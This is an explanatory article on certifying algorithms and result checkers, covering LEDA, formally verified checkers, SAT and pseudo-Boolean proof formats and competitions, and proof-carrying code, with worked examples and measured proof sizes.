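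To certify that a graph is planar, the solver lists each vertex's neighbours in counterclockwise order, because a drawing, the more obvious certificate, is awkward to check quickly. The checker traces the border of each region by arriving at a vertex along one edge and leaving by the next edge in that vertex's list, until it is back where it started. It then counts the regions and accepts if Euler's formula holds. The planarity program has 900 lines, and its two checkers have 35 and 95.

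In 1995 Mehlhorn and Näher made certificates a design principle for the whole LEDA library, and by 1999 they had rewritten much of it. Writing checkers also exposed unstated assumptions. For example, an early program for splitting a graph into well-connected parts assumed that every vertex had at least one edge. Certificates make the planarity program between two and ten times slower. According to LEDA's *Example Planarity Testing*, the library also offers a version without the Kuratowski certificate, which can report that a graph is not planar without giving a proof.

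Others have since applied the approach to software verifiers, programs that look for errors in other programs. Beyer (2025) presented this work in *Certifying Software Verification*, at a meeting on certifying algorithms. A verifier that finds no error can justify this result by supplying *invariants*, statements that stay true throughout the program's run and help a checker reconstruct the proof (*Circuit-Based Program Verification*, 2026).

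### When the input breaks the rules

Many programs work only for inputs that meet some condition, called a *precondition*. LEDA's planarity test, for example, requires that no edge join a vertex to itself. McConnell and colleagues define three grades of algorithm according to what happens when an input violates the precondition:

- A *strongly certifying* algorithm halts on every input. Its certificate proves either that the input violates the precondition or that the answer is correct, and shows which.
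- A *certifying* algorithm also halts on every input, but its certificate may prove only that at least one of these is true, without showing which.
- A *weakly certifying* algorithm offers the same proof as a certifying one whenever it halts, but it may run forever on an input that violates the precondition.

If the program allows every input, the grades coincide.

Binary search is certifying but not strongly certifying. It looks for a number in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. If the number is missing, the certificate is the pair of neighbouring entries it would have to lie between. Suppose a user searches for 7 in the unsorted list 1, 7, 3, 5, 9. The search compares 7 with 3, then with 5, then with 9, and reports that 7 is missing because 5 and 9 are neighbours. The checker accepts this wrong answer because the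 certificate proves only that either 7 is missing or the list is unsorted. Checking the order would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is designed to avoid.

A program that tries random assignments until one makes a logical formula true is weakly certifying if its precondition is that such an assignment exists. The assignment it finds is the certificate. The program never stops if no assignment makes the formula true.

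### A certificate for every program

McConnell and colleagues proved that every deterministic program, one that makes no random choices, has a weakly certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. If the program allows every input, the new version is strongly certifying. The certificate consists of the program's text, a formal proof that the program meets its specification, and a record of its run on the given input. The checker verifies the proof, replays the run and confirms that it ends with the given answer. Since the proof is the same for every input, its length doesn't affect how the running time grows.

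The theorem requires a formal correctness proof, but people want certificates mostly for programs that nobody has proved correct. Anyone who had the proof could trust the program without a certificate. The checker also has to repeat the whole computation.

McConnell et al. admit that the construction is impractical but find it encouraging, since a designer looking for a certificate knows that one exists. The encouragement seems limited, because the theorem doesn't guarantee a certificate any simpler than a full correctness proof. In slides for a later talk, Mehlhorn still believed that the opposite of the theorem should be true, but had been able to prove the theorem for every formal definition tried. Some colleagues suggested limiting the length of certificates and the time to check them. McConnell et al. reject this in their survey because it would exclude hard optimisation problems for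 which certificates have worked in practice.

For some tasks, weak certification is the best possible. One such task is to return the output of a given program on given data, with a guarantee that the program halts on that data. Running the program does this. A certifying version would have to halt even when the guarantee is false, and still return the right output whenever the program halts. But then someone could write a program that runs this version on the program's own text and returns something different, which is a contradiction.

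Researchers can take decades to find a simple certificate. A graph is *3-connected* if removing any two vertices leaves it in one piece. Fast tests have existed since 1973, but when McConnell and colleagues wrote their survey, the best certifying algorithm took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices. In *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt report a certifying test that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. Its certificate is a series of steps that builds the graph from four vertices that are all joined to one another.

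In other cases, checking is hard unless the solver provides more than the answer. A *priority queue* stores items and returns the smallest on request. McConnell and colleagues prove that catching every wrong answer immediately takes a checker about as many comparisons as sorting the items. If the queue also reveals where each new item belongs in sorted order, the checker needs only a constant amount of extra work per operation. Without this information, the overhead can be similarly small if the checker is allowed to report errors later, but by then the user may have acted on a wrong answer.

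### Algorithms that are only probably right

A *Monte Carlo* algorithm makes random choices, finishes within a fixed time and returns the right answer with a probability of, for example, at least three quarters. McConnell and colleagues explain why it is hard to make such an algorithm produce certificates that a deterministic checker can verify. If it could produce them without slowing down, and checking took no longer than solving, the user could run it repeatedly until the checker accepted. This would take at most 4/3 runs on average, and the answer would be certain. The result would be a *Las Vegas* algorithm, which is always right but whose running time depends on chance.

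For some problems, the best Monte Carlo algorithm is faster than every known Las Vegas algorithm. A certificate of this kind for one of these problems would be a discovery in its own right, since it would make it possible to get answers guaranteed to be correct faster than with any known method. Finding one is therefore at least as hard as finding a faster Las Vegas algorithm, but the argument doesn't prove that none exists.

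One solution is to prove the program itself correct, which may be feasible because Monte Carlo programs are often simple. Another is to let the checker make random choices too, as Freivalds' test does, and accept a small chance of error. McConnell and colleagues do this for finding a minimum-weight set of cycles that combine to give every other cycle in a graph. The solver supplies a certificate, and the randomised checker takes less time than the best known bound for finding the set.

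### Proving the checkers correct

When asked who checks the checker, Mehlhorn used to say that checkers are simple enough to assume correct. That assumption failed when Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues tried to prove LEDA's matching checker correct in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013). They found that the checker never tested whether the edges in the matching belonged to the graph. In the dating example, P and Q were not a possible couple, but the checker would have accepted P–Q and R–S as a largest matching because the two edges share no vertices and the limit is two. The introduction to their 2011 paper describes the gap more broadly, as a missing check that the edges form a matching at all.

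Alkassar and colleagues rewrote three LEDA checkers in C, for connectedness, shortest paths and matchings, and proved them correct. They used VCC, an automatic tool, to verify that each program tests exactly the conditions it should. They then used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify the mathematics, for example that Edmonds' conditions imply that a matching is as large as possible.

The matching checker has 124 lines of C. Its proof needed 263 lines of annotations for VCC and 560 lines in Isabelle. Across the three checkers, the annotations and Isabelle proofs were on average 6.7 times as long as the code. Developing the method and completing the first example took several months, but a computer can recheck all the proofs in just over a minute. For the function that computes Edmonds' limit, proving that no sum could exceed the largest number the computer can store was much harder than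 proving the formula itself.

The proofs cover the C versions, not LEDA's original C++ code. They also relied on people translating statements between the two tools by hand. In 2014, Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn removed the need for this translation by carrying out the whole proof in Isabelle (*Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*). They also verified LEDA's checker for non-planar graphs.

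In 2013 Alkassar and colleagues considered solvers as complex as those in LEDA intractable to verify. Researchers have since verified such solvers. *A Formal Correctness Proof of Edmonds' Blossom Shrinking Algorithm* (Abdulaziz and Mehlhorn, 2024) proves the standard matching algorithm correct. *IsaGraphLib* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues, 2026) presents about 300,000 lines of Isabelle that verify solvers for most of the main graph optimisation problems. People wrote some parts, language models wrote others, and the two wrote some together.

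The matching algorithm alone takes 10,460 lines, roughly 13 times as many as the annotations and proofs for the matching checker, but its users don't have to check each answer. If AI makes long proofs easy to produce, this advantage may outweigh the extra length more often. A verified checker still has the advantage of not being tied to one solver.

### Whether users must understand the certificate

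McConnell and colleagues require that users understand why a certificate proves the answer. Without this requirement, a solver could offer a log of its own run as a certificate. A checker could easily replay the log, but the log would prove the answer only if the solver's method were correct, and certificates were meant to avoid having to show that.

A formal proof can partly replace the user's understanding. Alkassar and colleagues point out that users of their verified checkers don't need to understand why the certificate proves the answer, because Isabelle has checked the argument. The log of a run also becomes acceptable if it comes with a verified proof that the method is correct, as in the construction for arbitrary programs.

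The fault in the matching checker suggests that a user's understanding was never a strong safeguard. Mehlhorn and Näher understood Edmonds' argument, yet they published the faulty checker in their 1999 book about LEDA. Alkassar and colleagues found the fault only when they attempted a formal proof.

Users still have to understand the specification. If the formal definition of a matching had also omitted the condition that its edges belong to the graph, the faulty checker would have met the specification, and the tools would have reported no error. Only someone who knew what a matching was supposed to be could have noticed the omission. Users who rely on the formal proof must also trust the software that checked it, whereas a reader can follow Edmonds' argument on paper.

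## Certificates from logic solvers

Most certificates in the previous section work for only one problem, such as matching or planarity, and somebody had to discover each one. Logic solvers use one kind of certificate for a much wider range of problems, because people can translate many questions into the same logical form.

Solvers for SAT, or *satisfiability*, look for values of variables that make a logical formula true. The formula is made of *clauses*, each of which joins *literals* (variables or their negations) with "or". It is true when every clause contains at least one true literal. For example, an engineer can write a formula that can be made true exactly when a chip can reach a forbidden state within 50 steps. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns values for the variables, which describe how the chip reaches that state. "Unsatisfiable" means that the chip cannot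 reach it within 50 steps.

A checker confirms "satisfiable" by putting the solver's values into the formula and checking each clause once. "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every assignment, and 100 variables allow more than 10³⁰ of them. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's results page, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), guarantees only the "satisfiable" answers and describes "unsatisfiable" answers as "not reliable". The organisers could test an "unsatisfiable" answer only by seeing whether another solver had found a solution. In the chip example, a wrong "unsatisfiable" is the more dangerous error, because the engineer would treat a faulty design as safe.

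### Refuting four clauses

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of a certificate for "unsatisfiable". The formula has four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so no assignment satisfies them all. A *clausal proof* shows this by adding clauses one at a time until it reaches the *empty clause*, which has no literals and so cannot be true. Here the proof adds the clause "x" and then the empty clause.

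To check the first step, the checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, since y is its only remaining literal. But then clause 2 has no true literal, which is a contradiction. So x must be true, and the checker adds "x" as clause 5. The second step needs no assumption. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 has no true literal. The checker has reached a contradiction from the formula alone, so it accepts the answer.

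This test is called *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP. It is easy with four clauses, but in a large formula the checker has to find the clauses that force a value. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, note that a single step may involve thousands of forced values. In the format called DRAT, the proof contains only the new clauses, so the checker must search for the old clauses that justify each one. A proof in the LRAT format lists them, in the order the checker needs them. With x written as 1, the example's two steps are:

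```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only x, and a zero ends the list of literals. The numbers 1 and 2 are hints that identify the clauses to use, and another zero ends the line. The second line adds clause 6, which has no literals, using clauses 5, 3 and 4. Instead of relying on the hints being correct, the checker confirms that each listed clause before the last forces a value and that the last produces a contradiction. It rejects the proof otherwise.

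Both formats also allow a proof to delete clauses, which saves memory and shortens the search. Deletions need no check because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

### Adding clauses that do not follow

Solvers also use shortcuts that go beyond logical deduction. Suppose a formula consists only of the clause "x or y". The clause "x" does not follow from it, because x could be false and y true. Adding "x" still cannot make the formula unsolvable, because no clause contains "not x", so any solution with x false remains a solution when x changes to true.

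The letters RAT in both formats stand for *resolution asymmetric tautology*, which generalizes this idea. A proof may add a clause C containing a literal l if, for every existing clause D that contains the negation of l, the clause formed by joining C to the rest of D passes the RUP test.

If a solution of the formula makes C false, changing l to true makes C true and can falsify only clauses that contain the opposite of l. Each of those clauses still has another true literal because, before the change, the combined clause was true and its part from C was false. Adding C is therefore safe. It may remove some solutions, but a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable.

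Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) state in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that adding and removing such clauses is enough to express every technique in the leading solvers of the time. Developers of very different solvers could therefore share one format and one checker.

### How long a proof must be

Every unsatisfiable formula has a clausal proof, but it may be extremely long. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a fast checker can confirm, where "short" means no longer than some fixed power of the input's length. SAT is in NP because the values that satisfy a formula serve as the certificate. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates.

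No format with a fast checker can provide short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas unless NP equals coNP. Such certificates would put SAT in coNP, and since every problem in NP translates into SAT, the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ, although nobody has proved it.

Some formats provably have no short certificates for certain problems. The oldest certificates for SAT solvers were *resolution proofs*, in which each step merges two clauses, "x or A" and "not x or B", into "A or B". The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have one of n holes to themselves. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of this principle grow exponentially with n. Stephen Cook had already found short proofs of it that introduce new variables as abbreviations. RAT steps allow such abbreviations, so DRAT also has short proofs of the principle.

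A solver writes each new clause to the proof as it learns it, so the proof can't be much longer than the run that produced it. In practice, when a formula has no short proof, the solver usually runs out of time before the proof becomes too long to check, and the user gets no answer. But a solver that uses methods the proof format cannot express efficiently may reach a correct answer without being able to certify it.

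### A proof of 200 terabytes

Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. Positive whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The question was whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that every triple contains both colours. The answer is no, because no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, although one does for the numbers up to 7,824.

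The formula has one variable for each number, set to true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Every triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. A computer can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second.

For 7,825, Heule and colleagues first reduced the formula to 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. They also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that appeared most often. Swapping the two colours throughout turns any solution into another, so this step is safe even though it doesn't follow from the formula. They then split the problem into a million parts, split those into billions of smaller ones, and solved them all in about two days on 800 processor cores.

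The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked it and published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. They described proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

Nobody can read such a proof, but it still meets McConnell and colleagues' demand that users understand why a certificate proves the answer. A user needs to understand only the rule for one step, since the checker applies the same rule to every step. The user also has to trust the translation of the problem into clauses. Here the translation produces two clauses per triple, and a reader can verify it by hand. In chip design, a large program usually does the translation, and the solver's proof does not cover mistakes in that program.

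### How the SAT Competition made proofs compulsory

In 2010, Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva warned in *Industrial-Strength Certified SAT Solving through Verified SAT Proof Checking* that solvers "can (and sometimes do) have bugs", even as companies were using them to verify large systems. That year, Robert Brummayer, Florian Lonsing and Armin Biere ran solvers on randomly generated formulas and found crashes, invalid solutions and wrong verdicts. Resolution proofs already existed, but developers had little reason to make their solvers produce them.

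In 2013 the SAT Competition, a regular contest between solvers, required proofs in its tracks for certified "unsatisfiable" answers and accepted several formats. According to a comparison published by the SAT Competition (2013), resolution proofs were fast to check but could be huge, and modifying a solver to produce them was hard. RUP proofs were typically small but could take a long time to check. All participants chose a format based on RUP, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), which announced that DRAT would be the only format that year. Proofs became mandatory in the main track in 2016, according to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025).

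In the 2025 SAT Competition, a solver had 5,000 seconds for each formula and the checker had 45,000 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. A developer with a new technique therefore had to find a way to certify its results or lose the points. The SAT Competition has a separate experimental track for techniques that no accepted proof format supports yet, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. The page also lists awards for AI-generated solvers, which must follow the rules of the track they enter, so those in the main track must produce certificates.

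*The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers found no wrong certificates and no buggy solvers, though checkers ran out of time in 44 cases. These results don't prove that the solvers were free of bugs, because 400 formulas exercise only part of their code.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A faulty checker would undermine all of this, so Cruz-Filipe and colleagues divided the checking between two programs. An existing program called DRAT-trim, which nobody had proved correct, did the difficult search and turned the DRAT proof into an LRAT proof. A simpler program then checked the LRAT proof. They wrote two versions of this program and proved one correct in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and the other in ACL2.

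A bug in DRAT-trim can make this arrangement reject a good proof, but cannot make it accept a false answer. DRAT-trim might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, which would do no harm. In November 2026, Philipp reported soundness bugs in three proof checkers, including DRAT-trim, which showed that the second check was useful.

A solver that has just learned a clause already knows which clauses it used to derive it. In *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) extended CaDiCaL, a leading solver, to write this information into an LRAT proof as it runs. This removed the need to search for those clauses separately, which typically took as long as solving the formula. In 2016 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had thought that producing LRAT directly would slow solvers down, use much more memory and perhaps require complicated code.

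The competition also raised its standards for checkers. The SAT Competition's *Call for Verified Proof Checkers* (2022) asked for formally verified checkers whose running time is polynomial in the combined size of the formula and proof. The choices in 2025 included GRAT and cake_lpr. The correctness proof for cake_lpr extends to its machine code, because a verified compiler produced that code.

Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a newer verified checker that is at least ten times faster than the others that Lammich knew of. It is as fast as lrat-trim, a highly optimised checker without a correctness proof. It can run alongside the solver and check each step as it arrives, so nobody has to store the whole proof. Lammich also verified the part that reads the formula from a file, because a checker that misreads its input could accept a proof about a different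 formula.

### Proof sizes and checking times in 2025 and 2026

In *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026) measured proof sizes on the 400 formulas from the 2025 competition. They ran CaDiCaL on one core for up to 5,000 seconds per formula, and a parallel solver on up to 3,072 cores for up to 300 seconds. Sizes are in GiB, a unit slightly larger than a gigabyte.

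| Solver | Median proof | Mean proof | Largest proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, 1 core | 0.5 | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| Parallel solver, 48 cores | 3.4 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| Parallel solver, 768 cores | 33.4 | 68.2 | 797.0 |
| Parallel solver, 3,072 cores | 128.4 | 227.2 | 2,011.3 |

Checking CaDiCaL's proofs never took more than a few minutes. Codel and colleagues said in 2025 that checking a proof generally takes about as long as solving the problem, but that LRAT proofs are much faster to check. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Some runs crashed while checking big proofs on the competition's new machines, which had 30 GB of memory each.

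Parallel solvers need certificates even more. They run many solvers at once, and these solvers exchange the clauses they learn. A single flipped bit in a clause can cause a wrong result, as Schreiber (2024) points out in *Trusted Scalable SAT w/ on-the-fly LRAT*. Götz and colleagues have each solver thread write its own proof file, then check the files in parallel. Each checker provisionally accepts clauses that its solver took from other threads, and a later stage confirms that another file contains a derivation of each one.

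The largest proof, about two tebibytes, came from a formula with only 273 variables. Solving the formula took 258 seconds and checking the proof took 127. Writing proofs slowed the solver by 13% to 24%, depending on the number of cores. For formulas that took over a minute to solve, checking then added 11% on average with 48 cores and 48% with 3,072.

Alternatively, each solver thread can have its own checker, which checks every clause immediately. The checker marks an approved clause with a fingerprint that only checkers can compute, and other threads may use the clause only if the fingerprint is valid. This method adds about 21% to the running time, according to Götz and colleagues, and leaves no proof for anyone else to examine. The notice *FMCAD'26* (2026) from SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, announced the first formally verified version, which takes less than 20% longer than unverified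 real-time checking.

The same group entered solvers with and without real-time checking in the 2026 competition. The checked version was "significantly weaker overall", according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). It also used a different underlying solver, so the result does not isolate the effect of checking.

### Optimisation and constraint solving

Some arguments are awkward to express in clauses but easy to express with arithmetic. VeriPB is a proof format based on inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1. In the pigeonhole problem with three pigeons and two holes, each variable is 1 if a given pigeon is in a given hole. Each pigeon must be in a hole, so its two variables add up to at least 1, and all six add up to at least 3. Each hole has room for only one pigeon, so the same six variables add up to at most 2. Adding the inequalities therefore gives a contradiction, and the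 proof stays short with more pigeons.

The format also covers optimisation. If the objective takes only whole-number values, a solver can prove that a solution with value c is a minimum by proving that no solution has a value of c − 1 or less. Solvers that produce VeriPB proofs now include CaDiCaL, the Glasgow Constraint Solver and CGSS, which looks for an assignment that violates as few clauses as possible. VeriPB has a formally verified checker, CakePB. In its main categories, the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition planned to allow an hour for solving, five hours for checking and 100 GB for each proof.

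### Why solver developers adopted certificates

One DRAT checker worked for every SAT solver and for any problem that people could translate into clauses, unlike Blum and Kannan's checkers or LEDA's. The format's designers also made proofs as easy as possible to produce, which left the hard work to the checker. Solvers were already learning the clauses, so producing most of the proof took little more than writing them down. Resolution proofs were easier to check, but the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) page says that no participant in recent years had shown any interest in providing them.

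The competition rule then made certificates a condition of winning. The hardware model checking competition also made certificates mandatory in 2024, more than two decades after *Certifying Model Checkers* had shown how to produce them. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that checking added little overhead and that the winner outperformed the best earlier tools, which did not produce certificates.

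Progress has been slower for *SMT solvers*, which extend SAT to formulas about numbers and data structures. Researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3, a widely used SMT solver. SMT proofs must also justify arithmetic and many ways of rewriting a formula, and no single format has become standard. SMT-COMP (2026), the field's competition, has no track for proofs. Requiring proofs there might not be enough, because developers would first need a format that covers most of what their solvers do.

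## Proof-carrying code: programs delivered with a safety proof

The certificates described so far support answers such as a matching or a verdict on a formula. In *proof-carrying code*, the answer is a program that the user intends to run, and the certificate is a proof that it is safe to run.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. They wanted to let applications install small pieces of their own code in an operating system's kernel, the central part that controls the machine. Code runs fast there, but a fault can crash the machine or expose every user's data. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, made the code's supplier responsible for proving it safe. The *host*, the computer that runs the code, checks the proof once and runs the code at full speed.

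### From a safety policy to a proof

The host starts by publishing a *safety policy*. It includes a *precondition*, which states what the host guarantees when it starts the code, such as which register holds the address of the data. The policy also fixes the logical rules that a proof may use and a procedure for computing a *verification condition*. This is a formula, computed from the code, whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy. The protocol then has four steps:

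1. The supplier compiles the program, computes its verification condition and finds a proof of that formula.
2. The supplier sends the machine code and the proof to the host.
3. The host computes the verification condition again from the machine code it received.
4. The host checks that the proof establishes this formula under the published rules, and runs the code only if it does.

The third step prevents the supplier from attaching a valid proof of some irrelevant formula. The host doesn't need to see the source code or trust the compiler, because the proof is about the machine code.

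Necula and Lee define safety with an *abstract machine*, a mathematical model of the processor that stops whenever the code attempts a forbidden read or write. They proved that if the code's verification condition is provable and the code starts in a state that meets the precondition, the machine never stops for this reason. The real processor can therefore run the code without checking each read and write.

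### The condition for seven instructions

Necula and Lee's example is a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each user program. Each entry has a tag and a data word, both eight bytes long. The user's code may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel starts the code with the address of the tag in register r0, so the data is at r0 + 8.

The following code adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it:

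```
1  r1 := r0 + 8            (address of the data)
2  r0 := memory[r0 + 8]    (the data)
3  r2 := memory[r1 - 8]    (the tag)
4  r0 := r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, go to 7
6  memory[r1] := r0
7  return
```

The host computes the condition by working backwards from the last instruction. For each read or write, it adds a requirement that the address be readable or writable. For each instruction that sets a register, it replaces that register in the condition with the value assigned to it.

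| Before instruction | What must be true |
|---|---|
| 7 | nothing |
| 6 | r1 is writable |
| 5 | if r2 ≠ 0, r1 is writable |
| 4 | the same |
| 3 | r1 − 8 is readable; if memory[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, r1 is writable |
| 2 | the same, and r0 + 8 is readable |
| 1 | r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable; if memory[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, r0 + 8 is writable |

The verification condition is that the precondition implies the last row. The proof is short because r0 + 8 − 8 simplifies to r0, and the precondition then guarantees each requirement. Because processor arithmetic wraps round at 2⁶⁴, the rule that allows this simplification applies only if r0 holds a valid 64-bit value, so the precondition has to include that too. The host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds, using a checker of about five pages of C.

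Working backwards through a loop never reaches its beginning, so the supplier adds an invariant for each loop. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) demonstrates this with a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant states that one register always points to a valid list and another holds an integer. The verification condition requires a proof that the invariant is true when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies whatever must be true after the loop. The host doesn't have to trust the invariant, because nobody can prove the condition if the invariant is false.

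### Why tampering does not help

If an attacker intercepts the seven instructions and deletes the fifth, the code always writes to the data word. The host computes the condition from the altered code, so the condition now requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The attached proof doesn't establish that, and the attacker can't write a new one, because the precondition allows the write only when the tag is not zero.

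Altering the proof doesn't help either, because the host rejects an invalid proof, and a different valid proof of the same condition does no harm.

Some changes to the code still pass the host's check. If the attacker changes the fourth instruction to add 2 instead of 1, the verification condition stays the same and the old proof is still valid. The program now gives the wrong result, but it still obeys the policy, which places no limits on the value it writes. Necula and Lee call their programs tamper-proof in the sense that the host detects any change that could violate its policy.

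### The packet filter experiment

A *packet filter* is a small program that examines each message arriving from a network and decides whether an application should receive it. Filters run often, so their speed matters. Operating systems of the time already let applications install them, usually through the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), in which the kernel interprets a filter written in a restricted language and checks each memory access as it happens.

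Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also required all jumps to go forward, so every filter was certain to finish.

| Filter | Accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
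| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets exchanged between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. A simple theorem prover found each one in 5 to 10 seconds, though it sometimes got stuck until the programmer added another fact about arithmetic.

Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The BPF versions were about ten times slower than the proof-carrying ones. *Software fault isolation* makes a filter safe by inserting a check before each memory access in the machine code. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters with these checks, even though the checks enforced a looser policy that let a filter read past the end of a packet. They also ran faster than filters written in a safe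 subset of the language Modula-3, whose compiler could not use the fact that every packet has at least 64 bytes.

The one-time proof check delayed the start. For the fourth filter, the time saved made up for this delay after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

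These programs suited the method because they were short and had no loops. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum in a loop. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and the host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. Proof length was another concern, because a proof can grow exponentially with the length of a program with many conditional jumps in a row.

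### Compilers that write the proofs

Programmers would not write invariants and proofs for large applications, so the next step was to have compilers produce them. A compiler for a type-safe language already has most of the information it needs. For example, if a variable's type is a pair of integers, that type determines which addresses the program may read through the variable. Ordinary compilers discard this information during compilation, while a *certifying compiler* keeps it and uses it to generate invariants and a proof. A bug in the compiler may produce a faulty program, but the host will reject the program if the fault makes it unsafe.

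Necula and Lee built such a compiler, called Touchstone, for a safe subset of C. SpecialJ, from Cedilla Systems, followed in 2000 and translated Java into machine code for ordinary PCs.

Necula also made the proofs much shorter. Wu (2005), in *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, reports that an earlier format took about four times as much space as the program. In SpecialJ, the host searched for the proof itself, and the supplier sent only a string of bits showing which rule to try at each choice. As with the hints in LRAT proofs, the host doesn't have to trust the bits, because wrong ones only make the search fail. The bits took up about an eighth as much space as the machine code, though Wu points out that this figure leaves out the Java class file that SpecialJ also sent, which described the types of every method.

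### What the host still had to trust

SpecialJ's proof checker was small, but the host also relied on much more code. Wu counts about 26,000 lines of trusted code, 23,000 of them in the program that computed verification conditions. If that program left out a requirement, the host would check a valid proof of the wrong formula.

Another 700 lines stated the rules that proofs could use, including rules about types. In Necula's system, for example, one rule allows the program to read the word at an address and the next word if the address has the type "pair". Appel and Felty (1999) observe in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* that Necula proved such rules on paper, outside the system, and that the host's checker assumed them. They add that such rules tie the host to one programming language and one compiler, because the rules describe how that compiler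 arranges data in memory.

Christopher League, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov found that one of SpecialJ's rules was wrong. League (2002) describes the error as a major security hole that had gone undetected for more than three years, in the slides of a talk, *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*.

The rule concerned method calls. Every Java object contains a pointer to a table of its methods. To run `x.toString()`, the compiled program looks up `toString` in x's table and passes x itself to the method it finds. SpecialJ's rule allowed the program to pass a different object, y, declared to have the same class as x. This is unsafe because either object may belong to a subclass with a different layout.

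League shows how to exploit this. Objects of one class hold a pointer to an array, and their `toString` method writes a number into that array. Objects of a second class hold an ordinary integer in the same position. The attacker's program looks up the method in an object of the first class and passes it an object of the second. The method then treats the integer as an address and writes to memory there, so the attacker can choose where it writes by choosing the integer.

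A correct compiler always passes x, so testing its output would never have revealed the fault. The fault could only have mattered with code written to exploit it, which is the kind of code that proof-carrying code was supposed to stop.

### Foundational proof-carrying code

Appel and Felty had already begun to move the typing rules out of the trusted base. Their system defines a type as a property of an address and the contents of memory, and the supplier must prove each typing rule from that definition. A supplier can then use any language or compiler, as long as the proof also justifies the typing rules it uses.

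Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, also removed the program that computes verification conditions. The host instead has a logical description of what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory. The description of a load instruction, for example, requires that the address be readable, so it gives no next state for a forbidden load. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, wherever in memory the host loads it. The supplier has to prove that the machine code is safe in this sense, using only standard logic and arithmetic.

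The description covers only part of the processor's instruction set. The host treats any instruction missing from the description as illegal, so an omission can make the host reject a safe program but can't make it accept an unsafe one.

Appel, Michael and colleagues built the smallest useful proof checker they could for Sparc processors (*A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, 2003). The table compares the lines of code in the checker's trusted base with Wu's count for SpecialJ.

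| Component | SpecialJ | Foundational checker |
|---|---|---|
| Computing verification conditions | 23,000 | none |
| Proof checker | 1,400 | 803 |
| Proof search | 800 | none |
| Axioms and typing rules | 700 | 295 |
| Description of the processor | in the first row | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | in the first row | 105 |
| Total | about 26,000 | 2,668 |

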